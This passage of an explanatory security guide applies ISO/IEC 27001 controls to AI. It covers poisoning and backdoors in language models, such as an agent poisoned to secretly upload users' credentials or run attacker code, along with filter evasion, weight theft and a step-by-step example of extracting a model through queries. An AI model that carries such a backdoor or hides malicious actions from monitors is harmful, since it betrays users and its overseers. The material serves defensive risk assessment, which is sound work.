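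*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also use permitted channels on ordinary websites, such as comment sections, to place text on other people's pages. Because developers filter web pages before training on them, the paper also gives a way to estimate whether hostile content survives collection and filtering. Judging data by the website it came from is therefore risky, since a stranger's comment can appear on a reputable site.

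### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption, usual in earlier studies, that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is more than most attackers could write and place. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute carried out the study jointly.

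The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They generally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success had depended on this percentage, the largest models would have needed about twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

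The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The study's findings are limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour and the researchers didn't test whether a back door from the initial training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a back door that switched the model's language from English to German.

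### Follow-ups and a dispute

Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The back door made an agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program.

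One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. With this trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of the test requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the last, so the later stages didn't remove the back door. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the final figure was 10.5 per cent.

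Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, a two-hundredth of the original amount, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain. But 2,500 is ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, which suggests that more complicated behaviour requires more poison. The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters, because all the models saw the same amount of text.

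Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, separated the two in fine-tuning. Their attacker publishes a poisoned agent for download. The agent works normally until the date it receives falls in 2026. It then carries out the user's request but also uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it.

The researchers varied the number of poisoned and clean examples independently across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable back door, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Reliable back doors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The count therefore mattered more than the percentage for creating a reliable back door, although the threshold was higher than for gibberish. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded credentials even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier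 to discover.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for another kind of poison, whose success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned. In one test, they instructed a language model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer in which a filter detected the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers still began to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country. In tests with another target, Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

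The two findings may be compatible. A back door responds to a trigger that clean data rarely contains, so adding clean data does little to correct it. A general preference affects many answers, so clean examples probably counteract it. The same reasoning applies to overall quality, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models as declining when the poisoned share of the data rises. Most of the datasets in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments also consisted entirely of poisoned answers, which is closer to the case of a company that buys or downloads a complete dataset than to one with 40 dishonest merchants.

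### Counts and percentages in a risk assessment

A company that measures its exposure only as a percentage can underestimate the risk of a back door. Suppose the payments company ignores any group of merchants that supplies less than 2 per cent of its feedback. The 40 false merchants supply 3,000 records, or 1.5 per cent, so the company ignores them. If the company grows to 2 million records a week, their share falls to 0.15 per cent, but they still supply 3,000 false records. The growth may also help the attackers, because 40 new accounts are harder to spot among more merchants.

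The assessors should therefore estimate how many records one group could submit and how difficult that would be. The 40 merchants submit 75 records each, so an attacker who needs 250 records needs only four accounts. The difficulty of opening a merchant account then affects the likelihood of an attack more than the size of the dataset does.

The figure of 250 comes from language models and may be far too high or too low for a fraud classifier, but the company can measure its own threshold. On an isolated copy of last week's data, the data scientists could add 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 false records with an invented trigger, train a test model on each version and see how many records it takes for the back door to work. They should repeat each run, because chance has a large effect near the threshold. In one case, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models with the same numbers of poisoned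 and clean examples and got attack success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

The risk register should still record the percentage alongside the count, since general damage seems to depend on it.

### What the controls in Annex A block

Most of the relevant Annex A controls are effective against unauthorised changes to stored data. They do less about the other two routes.

| Control | What it blocks | What it misses |
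|---|---|---|
| 8.3 Information access restriction | Changes to stored labels or weights by people and programs without permission | False reports from merchants, and changes by an intruder who has stolen an authorised person's password |
| 8.32 Change management | Unapproved bulk changes to stored labels or to the training program | False records that arrive in the normal weekly feedback |
| 8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments | Damage to production data or weights from an experiment or a compromised research machine | Poison in the feedback that the company itself moves from production to training |
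| 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance | Models with obvious general damage, whatever the route | Failures on cases that the tests don't include, and back doors with an unknown trigger |
| 5.19 to 5.22 Supplier controls | Models, data and labelling from suppliers that fail the company's checks, and unannounced new versions | Poison from a supplier that deceives the company or has been deceived itself |
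| 5.23 Use of cloud services | Access by outsiders to training data on rented servers | Poison in the data that the company uploads |
| 8.7 Protection against malware | Known malicious program code in a downloaded model file | A back door in the weights, which are only numbers |
| 8.19 Installation of software on operational systems | Models from unapproved sources, and files that somebody has swapped | A poisoned model from an approved source |

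The permitted channel is the weakest point. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* maps the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 to the standard's clauses and Annex A controls, and it lists no counterpart for the SP 800-53 control on checking inputs. The mapping isn't ISO/IEC's own and may be incomplete, but it supports the company's decision to add its own control for screening feedback.

That screening belongs where feedback passes from production to training. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning, and allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. This separation keeps payment records off machines where they aren't needed, but it can't isolate the classifier from merchants, because the company brings their reports into the training environment every week.

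Change management can help at the same point. If the company treats each weekly batch as one change, the data owner's approval of the batch also counts as approval of the change.

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding targeted attacks. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 payments, ten of them stolen-card payments at the electronics shop. If the poisoned classifier gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice among the usual weekly variations.

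Experiments with language models confirm this. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. The larger poisoned models in *SilentCall* averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original on 18 benchmarks. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a chosen task succeeded in over 80 per cent of cases when 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned, while benchmark scores remained stable. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This is a sensible check on a publisher's claims about quality, but the poisoned models would probably pass it.

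Supplier controls work best where there is a contract. The company can require the firm that labels its support conversations to have two people label each conversation independently and to record who they were. It can then look for labellers who disagree with their colleagues unusually often. This would make it easier to detect sabotage by a single resentful labeller, like the case in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

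The publisher of a free language model hasn't agreed to let companies inspect its training data, so a company with doubts can only refuse to use the model or choose another. Under the ETSI standard, a company that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place, so someone at least has to consider whether to use the model before downloading it.

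A company that uses a secure cloud provider still has to check its own data, because the provider can protect that data from outsiders and still train a model on poisoned examples in it. Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which trained the model on the harmful examples they uploaded.

### Why a matching checksum is not enough

A checksum is a file fingerprint like those the company keeps in its lineage records. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

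Checksums and digital signatures can show that data hasn't changed since someone computed the checksum or signed the file, but not that the data was accurate at that time. A merchant's false report can pass unaltered from the feedback store to the training program, and its checksum will match at every step.

In the 2023 study, a checksum stops the attack through expired domains, because the attacker's image has a different checksum from the original. It doesn't stop the attack on Wikipedia, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when somebody computes the checksum.

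Checksums also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues compared images from LAION-400M with the originals, they found that about 183 million of 408 million had changed by August 2022. A strict check would have discarded all of these, although none of the domains they sampled looked malicious. Checksums are also useful only if somebody checks them, and nearly all the third-party programs for downloading two older face datasets ignored the published values. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended.

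Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The training system signs each new version of the classifier, and the scoring servers load only files with a valid signature. This prevents an intruder from swapping the weights between training and use. Signing takes little computing time, but the company has to protect the signing key, because anyone who steals it can sign a poisoned model.

ETSI requires developers to publish checksums of the components they make available. Open Security Architecture links signed components to control 8.19, so a company can require a signature check in its installation rules. A poisoned model from the dishonest publisher in *SilentCall* would pass this check, because the publisher can sign it with their own key.

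### What a random sample can find

Reading a random sample of the feedback seems an obvious way to find false reports. Suppose 250 of the 200,000 records are poisoned and a reviewer reads 1,000 of them. The chance that a randomly chosen record is clean is 1 − 250/200,000 = 0.99875. The chance that all 1,000 are clean is therefore about

0.99875¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29

So in nearly three out of ten cases, the reviewer sees no poisoned record. In the other cases, the reviewer still has to recognise one, which is difficult because a single false report looks like a real one. The table is based on the assumption that the reviewer recognises one in five poisoned records and needs ten seconds per record.

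| Records reviewed | Working time | Chance that the sample contains poison | Chance that the reviewer recognises any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 71% | 22% |
| 2,400 | 6.7 hours | 95% | 45% |
| 12,000 | 33 hours | almost 100% | 95% |

Repeating the review each week helps less than it would if each review had an independent chance of catching the attack, because a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for in the first week probably won't know in later weeks. With independent chances, an attack that added 250 false records every week would escape all nine weekly reviews of 1,000 records only about one time in ten.

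A targeted sample is much more efficient. Suppose merchants who joined in the past month submitted 5,000 of the records, including all 250 false ones. A random review of 100 of these 5,000 records would miss all the false ones less than 1 per cent of the time. The reviewer should also see each merchant's reports together, because 75 nearly identical reports are more suspicious than any one of them. Attackers who expect this can open accounts months in advance and vary their reports, but doing so takes time and effort.

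### Supplementary measures and how attackers get round them

The company can add several measures that Annex A doesn't spell out. None is reliable alone against an attacker who adapts to it, but some make an attack considerably harder.

Provenance records take little effort to keep and are mainly useful after an attack. For public training data, the ETSI standard recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. They can then use the records to check whether a reported attack affected their data. The records don't prevent poisoning, and a web address won't reveal a hostile comment on a reputable page.

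Source limits restrict how much any one contributor can affect the model. If the company uses at most ten reports a week from each merchant in its first three months, the 40 false accounts can place 400 records instead of 3,000. However, the classifier also learns less from honest new merchants, who may be the first to see a new kind of fraud. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts or waiting three months.

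A delay before training gives people time to notice false data. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed taking articles in random order, or holding edits back long enough for trusted moderators to undo malicious ones. The payments company could similarly hold each report for two weeks. Some cardholders would dispute payments in that time that a merchant had reported as legitimate, but the classifier would always be two weeks behind on the newest fraud.

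Filtering removes suspicious records before training. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, two filters, one based on word frequencies and one on a language model's judgement, detected every poisoned example in a standard attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. On clean data, they wrongly flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of examples. At the same error rates, a filter for payment records would flag 7,200 to 15,600 good records a week, which the company would have to discard or spend 20 to 43 hours checking by hand.

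The same kinds of filter mostly failed against *Phantom Transfer*. None detected more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked. In all, they tested 11 defences on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. Having another model rewrite every answer had mixed results. With GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced the rate at which the poisoned model named Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78 to 24 per cent, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

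Poison that looks like ordinary writing is also hard to filter. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the malicious behaviour in a conversation with documents that only described it, for instance in a note about a software change. The attack succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time with the less conspicuous descriptions and 3.2 per cent of the time with the demonstrations.

A filter can still be worthwhile because it raises the number of records an attacker has to submit. If the attacker needs 250 false records to get through and the filter removes 90 per cent, the attacker has to submit 2,500. At 75 records per account, that takes 34 accounts instead of four. With the limit of ten reports per new merchant also in place, the filter would leave about 40 of the original 3,000 false records. These figures assume that the filter keeps working after the attacker has studied it, and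 the experiments give little reason to expect that.

Trusted test sets should contain labels that an attacker can't influence. The payments company could build one from payments whose outcome a bank has confirmed, and check results separately for each kind of shop and merchant. In the earlier example, the ten missed payments at the electronics shop would then appear as a complete failure in one group instead of a tiny change in the average. Confirmed outcomes take time to arrive, and somebody has to keep the set up to date. An attacker can still avoid detection by using a trigger that no test payment contains.

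Downloaded models need other checks, because the company doesn't have the original training data. Fine-tuning on clean support conversations doesn't reliably remove a back door. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the first stage of clean training made the back door usable, because it taught the model the conversation format the agent uses.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested several ways of finding their back door. One was to increase the randomness of the model's output and look for malicious actions that occur without the trigger. This requires the weights and a way of recognising such actions. Another was to compare the weights with those of a clean model built by the same recipe. The clean model must be trained first, which is more realistic for a large model repository than for a payments firm. An attacker can prepare for the randomness test with additional training, which appeared to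 halve the rate at which one poisoned model produced malicious actions without the trigger, from 1.28 to 0.66 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

They also built a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. However, all the malicious actions were the same upload, so its performance against other attacks is unknown. Hu and colleagues likewise consider checks on actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. For the support assistant, this means deciding which actions it may take and which of those need a person's approval.

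## Protecting a model from theft

Annex A has many controls against weight theft, because copying the weights file without permission breaks a rule about who may read it. It offers much less against model extraction, which a customer can carry out with permitted queries. A company that treats model theft as a single risk can easily spend its whole budget on protecting the file. ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on model stealing, a term ISO27001security describes broadly enough to include the theft of training data and prompts.

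### Following the weight file

During training, the program saves checkpoints on the research cluster. Control 8.3 restricts who can read them, and control 8.10 requires the company to delete information it no longer needs. Deleting checkpoints after two weeks would leave 20 on the cluster instead of 520.

The finished weights then go into storage, where several controls protect them. The company sets the rules for access (5.15), gives each person and program an identity (5.16), protects passwords and keys (5.17) and checks identities securely at login, for instance with a second factor (8.5). It also grants, reviews and removes access rights (5.18). If a data scientist moves to the marketing department in May and the company reviews access only in December, he can read the weights for seven months without needing them. A data scientist can also easily undermine control 5.17 by accident if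 he writes a storage key into a notebook, because everyone who receives the notebook then has access.

Control 8.2 covers privileged access, such as an administrator's. The owner of the weights might authorize four people to read them, but if six other people administer the storage system and can open any file on it, ten people can read the weights. The company can reduce that number by encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a separate system, so that administrators can repair the storage without being able to read the weights.

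Deploying a model puts more copies of its weights on every scoring server, at the standby site and in the backups. RAND, an American research institute, lists targeting less secure copies among 38 ways of attacking weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on knowing where the copies are.

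Copies that leave the organisation are even harder to control. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been sending LLaMA to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so stronger passwords at either company would probably not have prevented the leaks.

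Staff are a similar problem, because some of them need access to do their work. Control 6.1 requires background checks on candidates before they join and ongoing checks afterwards. These can reveal a false CV or a conviction for fraud, but a data scientist with a clean record may later decide to copy the weights when a competitor offers her a job. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought it impossible to secure weights unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

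RAND suggests easing this conflict by letting people use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At the payments company, a data scientist could run test payments through the classifier and examine its errors, but would have no command for downloading the file. Control 8.3 is broad enough to cover this arrangement, but an organisation could also comply with simple file permissions.

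Control 8.12 covers measures against data leakage, such as programs that inspect outgoing data. These can compare outgoing files with the fingerprint of the weights, but compressing the weights changes the fingerprint. They can also look for unusual volumes of outgoing data. If the classifier takes up 200 megabytes, an upload of that size from a laptop that normally sends 20 megabytes a day should stand out. A thief who sends 5 megabytes a day would need 40 days but might escape notice.

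The 14 controls in theme 7 of Annex A cover physical security, including entry to buildings, storage media and the disposal of equipment. A locked server room doesn't protect the data on old disks if the company sells them without wiping them. Physical attacks can be cheap. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a device remotely.

### Why encryption doesn't protect a running model

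Control 8.24 requires rules for using cryptography, including managing keys. The company can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit between machines. To score a payment, however, a server has to multiply the payment's details by the weights, and an ordinary processor can do this only with unencrypted numbers. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for most large models.

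The scoring server decrypts the encrypted model file when it starts and keeps the weights readable in its memory until the next release, usually for a week. Encryption protects the company if somebody steals a disk or finds a lost backup, but not if an intruder takes control of the server, because the intruder can then read the memory or request the key as the server does.

Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that neither the machine's other software nor its administrator can read. Before the key system releases the key, the processor sends it signed proof of which program is running in that area. If an administrator replaced the scoring program with one that copies the weights, the key system would not release the key.

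The experts interviewed by RAND overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a valuable next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists and officials to rank the areas where progress would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth, so both still needed work two years later. The payments company can rent machines with some form of confidential computing today, but it should check which attacks the supplier's guarantee covers, since commercial guarantees often exclude physical tampering with the chip.

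### RAND's five security levels

ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation decide how much security it needs. A company that keeps its model weights on laptops and has accepted the risk might therefore hold the same certification as one that keeps them on guarded servers. RAND sees this flexibility as a problem when a theft could harm people outside the organisation, and proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

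| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, login with a second factor, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
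| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete isolation of stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND developed the levels from published attacks and interviews with 32 experts. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams rather than a standard for compliance.

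A well-run ISMS that applies Annex A in the usual way probably comes closest to SL2, which consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and the person most likely to steal the payments company's weights is an employee who is about to leave. The company should therefore adopt SL3's measures against insiders, even if it has no reason to fear a foreign intelligence agency.

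The levels also leave out know-how, which an employee can take without copying a file. At the payments company, a departing data scientist who remembers which 20 features of a payment best predict fraud could save a competitor months of work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to techniques and design ideas, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation, and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. RAND considers such ideas harder to protect than weights, but finds that the lower levels mostly match what good companies may already do.

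### The 2026 draft for the highest level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level into a draft standard, version 0.1, written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants the leading AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

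The draft has requirements that an ordinary ISMS would hardly ever include:

- The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, every system that reads the weights is in a further isolated area, a "weight enclave", where only tested and signed programs run and nobody may write code interactively.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so a thief can't quickly remove the weights even if every other measure fails.
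- Staff belong to one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter protected rooms unescorted, with two present at all times, and the organisation screens them again every 13 months.
- The rooms have shielding and, where safety rules allow, no windows. Wireless devices are forbidden. Racks that hold the most sensitive machines weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, because a capable attacker can reconstruct data from such signals.
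- Developers agree security features with chip manufacturers during the design of the chip, years before they can buy it. These include protection against tampering with the parts where data is unencrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a first draft doesn't make it achievable.

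The limit on outgoing data also works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte a second, copying the weights takes about 23 days. Copying a 200-megabyte fraud classifier would take 200 seconds. The payments company couldn't solve this by lowering the limit, because its 2 million scores a day, at 100 bytes each, already come to 200 megabytes, the size of the whole model. Model size may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some found very useful and others found both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

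A more basic limitation is that the draft's protected network has no public interface, and so no outside customers. The draft counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could use them to imitate the model. But the payments company sells its model's scores, so it can't avoid model extraction by closing its network to outsiders.

### Extracting a small model

A very small fraud model shows how extraction works. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds a fixed number called the bias, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the model has two features, x₁ and x₂, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5:

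z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The attacker knows the form of the model but not the three numbers, which he can find with three queries. He reverses the second formula by calculating the log-odds of each score, which is the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score) and equals z.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score | Log-odds | Rounded score | Log-odds of rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
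| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.499 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.500 | 0.4 | −0.405 |

With both features at zero, the log-odds equal the bias, which is 0.5. Raising only x₁ to 1 increases the log-odds by about 2, which is the first weight. Raising only x₂ to 1 lowers them by 1, so the second weight is −1. The attacker now has the whole model, apart from rounding errors in the fourth decimal place of the scores.

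If the company rounds its scores to one decimal place, the same calculation gives about 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41. These are noticeably wrong, but the copy still works. Suppose both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of each other, and customers reject payments with a true score above 0.5. The copy and the original would then disagree on only about 0.6 per cent of payments. Rounding to two decimal places would hardly protect the model, because the attacker would get 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49.

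The attacker can overcome the rounding by sending more queries. The rounded score changes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the exact score is 0.65. He keeps x₂ at zero and varies x₁, halving the search interval each time, and locates this change at x₁ ≈ 0.0595 after about ten queries. Ten more locate the change from 0.7 to 0.8 at x₁ ≈ 0.2993. Between these points the log-odds rise from 0.619 to 1.099, and dividing the increase of 0.480 by the distance of 0.240 gives the correct weight of 2 for x₁. A third search finds the other weight, so rounding increases the number of queries needed from three to about thirty.

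A real fraud classifier is harder to copy. An attacker can still copy a logistic regression with 200 features using only 201 exact scores, but most modern classifiers have no such simple formula. The company may also add features that a customer cannot see or set, such as how often a card has appeared at other shops. The attacker then has to settle for a model that behaves similarly.

### From prediction services to language models

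Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated extraction on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They used the log-odds method on logistic regressions and a different method on decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML's with 1,150. They also showed that returning only the class, without the scores, slowed extraction but didn't prevent it.

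Nobody has publicly shown how to recover all of a large language model's weights from its answers, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). That layer turns an internal list of perhaps 2,000 numbers into a score for each of up to 100,000 possible next tokens, so the scores vary in only about 2,000 independent ways. By collecting enough outputs, the researchers could count these ways and reconstruct the layer, up to a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the answers.

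The 2024 paper "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars. The paper estimates that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost less than 2,000 dollars. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The last layer is a small part of such a model and isn't much use alone, so the result is more a warning about providing detailed outputs than a practical way to steal a language model.

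Distillation is the practical way to copy a model's behavior. A developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. The second model has different weights, and perhaps a different design, but learns to answer similarly. Developers regularly distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a form of model extraction when they use someone else's model without permission.

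### Copying campaigns reported in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used distillation on OpenAI's models. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 letter to a committee of the US Congress. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter describes third-party services that help users get round access restrictions. That same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

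The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger attack. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that Anthropic considers it the largest known attack of its kind on Claude.

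| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What the operators wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning and other advanced abilities |

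Anthropic identified the first three companies from technical traces such as network addresses and, in some cases, from what other firms had seen on their own platforms. It watched MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reports distillation activity since early July. The operators wanted the models' protected reasoning, which OpenAI leaves out of the final answer. They manipulated their exchanges with the models to get it, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

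Alibaba denies wrongdoing, and nobody has independently verified the accusation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* notes. China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accusers have interests too. Anthropic uses its report to argue for export controls on chips. Critics note that American developers have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

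The reports are fairly good evidence that somebody sent these queries, because Anthropic can count them in its own logs. They are weaker evidence of who was behind the queries, and they don't show how much the copied answers improved any rival model. Anthropic attributes less than one per cent of its total for the three companies to DeepSeek.

According to The Decoder, Google's head of security, John Hultquist, warns that smaller companies with their own models face the same risk. This seems plausible for the payments company, because a fraud classifier is much simpler than Claude and a competitor might need only a few hundred thousand scores to build a useful imitation.

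### Why access control doesn't stop a paying customer

A competitor with a contract passes the payments company's access checks like any other customer, and may not need unusual queries to copy the classifier. A large shop that sends 100,000 real payments a month receives a score for each, and could use these examples to train its own classifier. The copy would work well for that shop's kind of payment but poorly for others, because a supermarket learns little from its queries about how the classifier scores jewellery purchases. Several shops could pool their scores to fill the gaps.

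Spreading the queries across many accounts makes copying still harder to detect. In the Alibaba case, 28.8 million interactions over 45 days through 25,000 accounts come to about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary office worker might send. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with unrelated requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. The pattern appears only when somebody compares accounts and finds thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same ability, and such monitoring can also flag honest customers.

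Copiers can avoid even this comparison by buying records of other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs from legitimate accounts. The original customers were using the model normally, so its owner had nothing suspicious to detect at the time.

### What the defences cost honest customers

RAND's SL3 includes a limit on the number of queries per set of credentials. Suppose an imitation of the fraud classifier needs 500,000 scores and the company allows each account 10,000 a day. A competitor then needs 50 days with one account or one day with 50 accounts. A shop that usually sends 4,000 payments a day may send 15,000 on its busiest day of the year and lose its fraud checks once it passes the limit. A limit in proportion to each customer's normal business, with a quick way to raise it, would cause less harm and still stop a new customer who suddenly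 sends ten times the expected volume.

The company could return only "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a score. This gives a copier much less information per query, but it also removes detail that customers pay for. A jeweller may want to examine every payment above 0.3, while a supermarket only has time for those above 0.8, and three fixed bands can't suit both. Rounding scores to two decimals would barely affect customers but, as the small model shows, it gives almost no protection against copying. The company could offer bands by default and exact scores to customers it knows well.

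This makes checks on customers more important. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Honest students and small firms therefore face more paperwork than established companies. The payments company sells to 5,000 businesses under contract, so it can check them with little disruption, perhaps a day's delay for each new customer. But confirming who a customer is reveals little about what they intend, and a competitor can ask a genuine shop to send the queries.

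A watermark doesn't prevent copying but can help to prove it. The company secretly chooses, say, 20 unusual but harmless payments and always gives them high scores. A model trained on the company's answers may learn to repeat these odd scores. If an independently built model had a 5 per cent chance of giving each payment a high score, independently of the others, it would match at least ten of the 20 less than once in 50 million times. The company needs a way to query the suspected copy, however, and the copy may not have learned the watermark if the copier never sent those payments or similar ones to the original model.

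A security team could overlook that watermarks of this kind also weaken integrity. ISO/IEC's definition of integrity includes accuracy, and the company would be deliberately giving wrong scores. If it altered one score in every 1,000, a shop with 100,000 payments a month would receive 100 wrong scores and might turn away honest buyers. The company should therefore put the marks on invented payments that no real customer is likely to send, but a copier who uses real payments is then less likely to pick them up.

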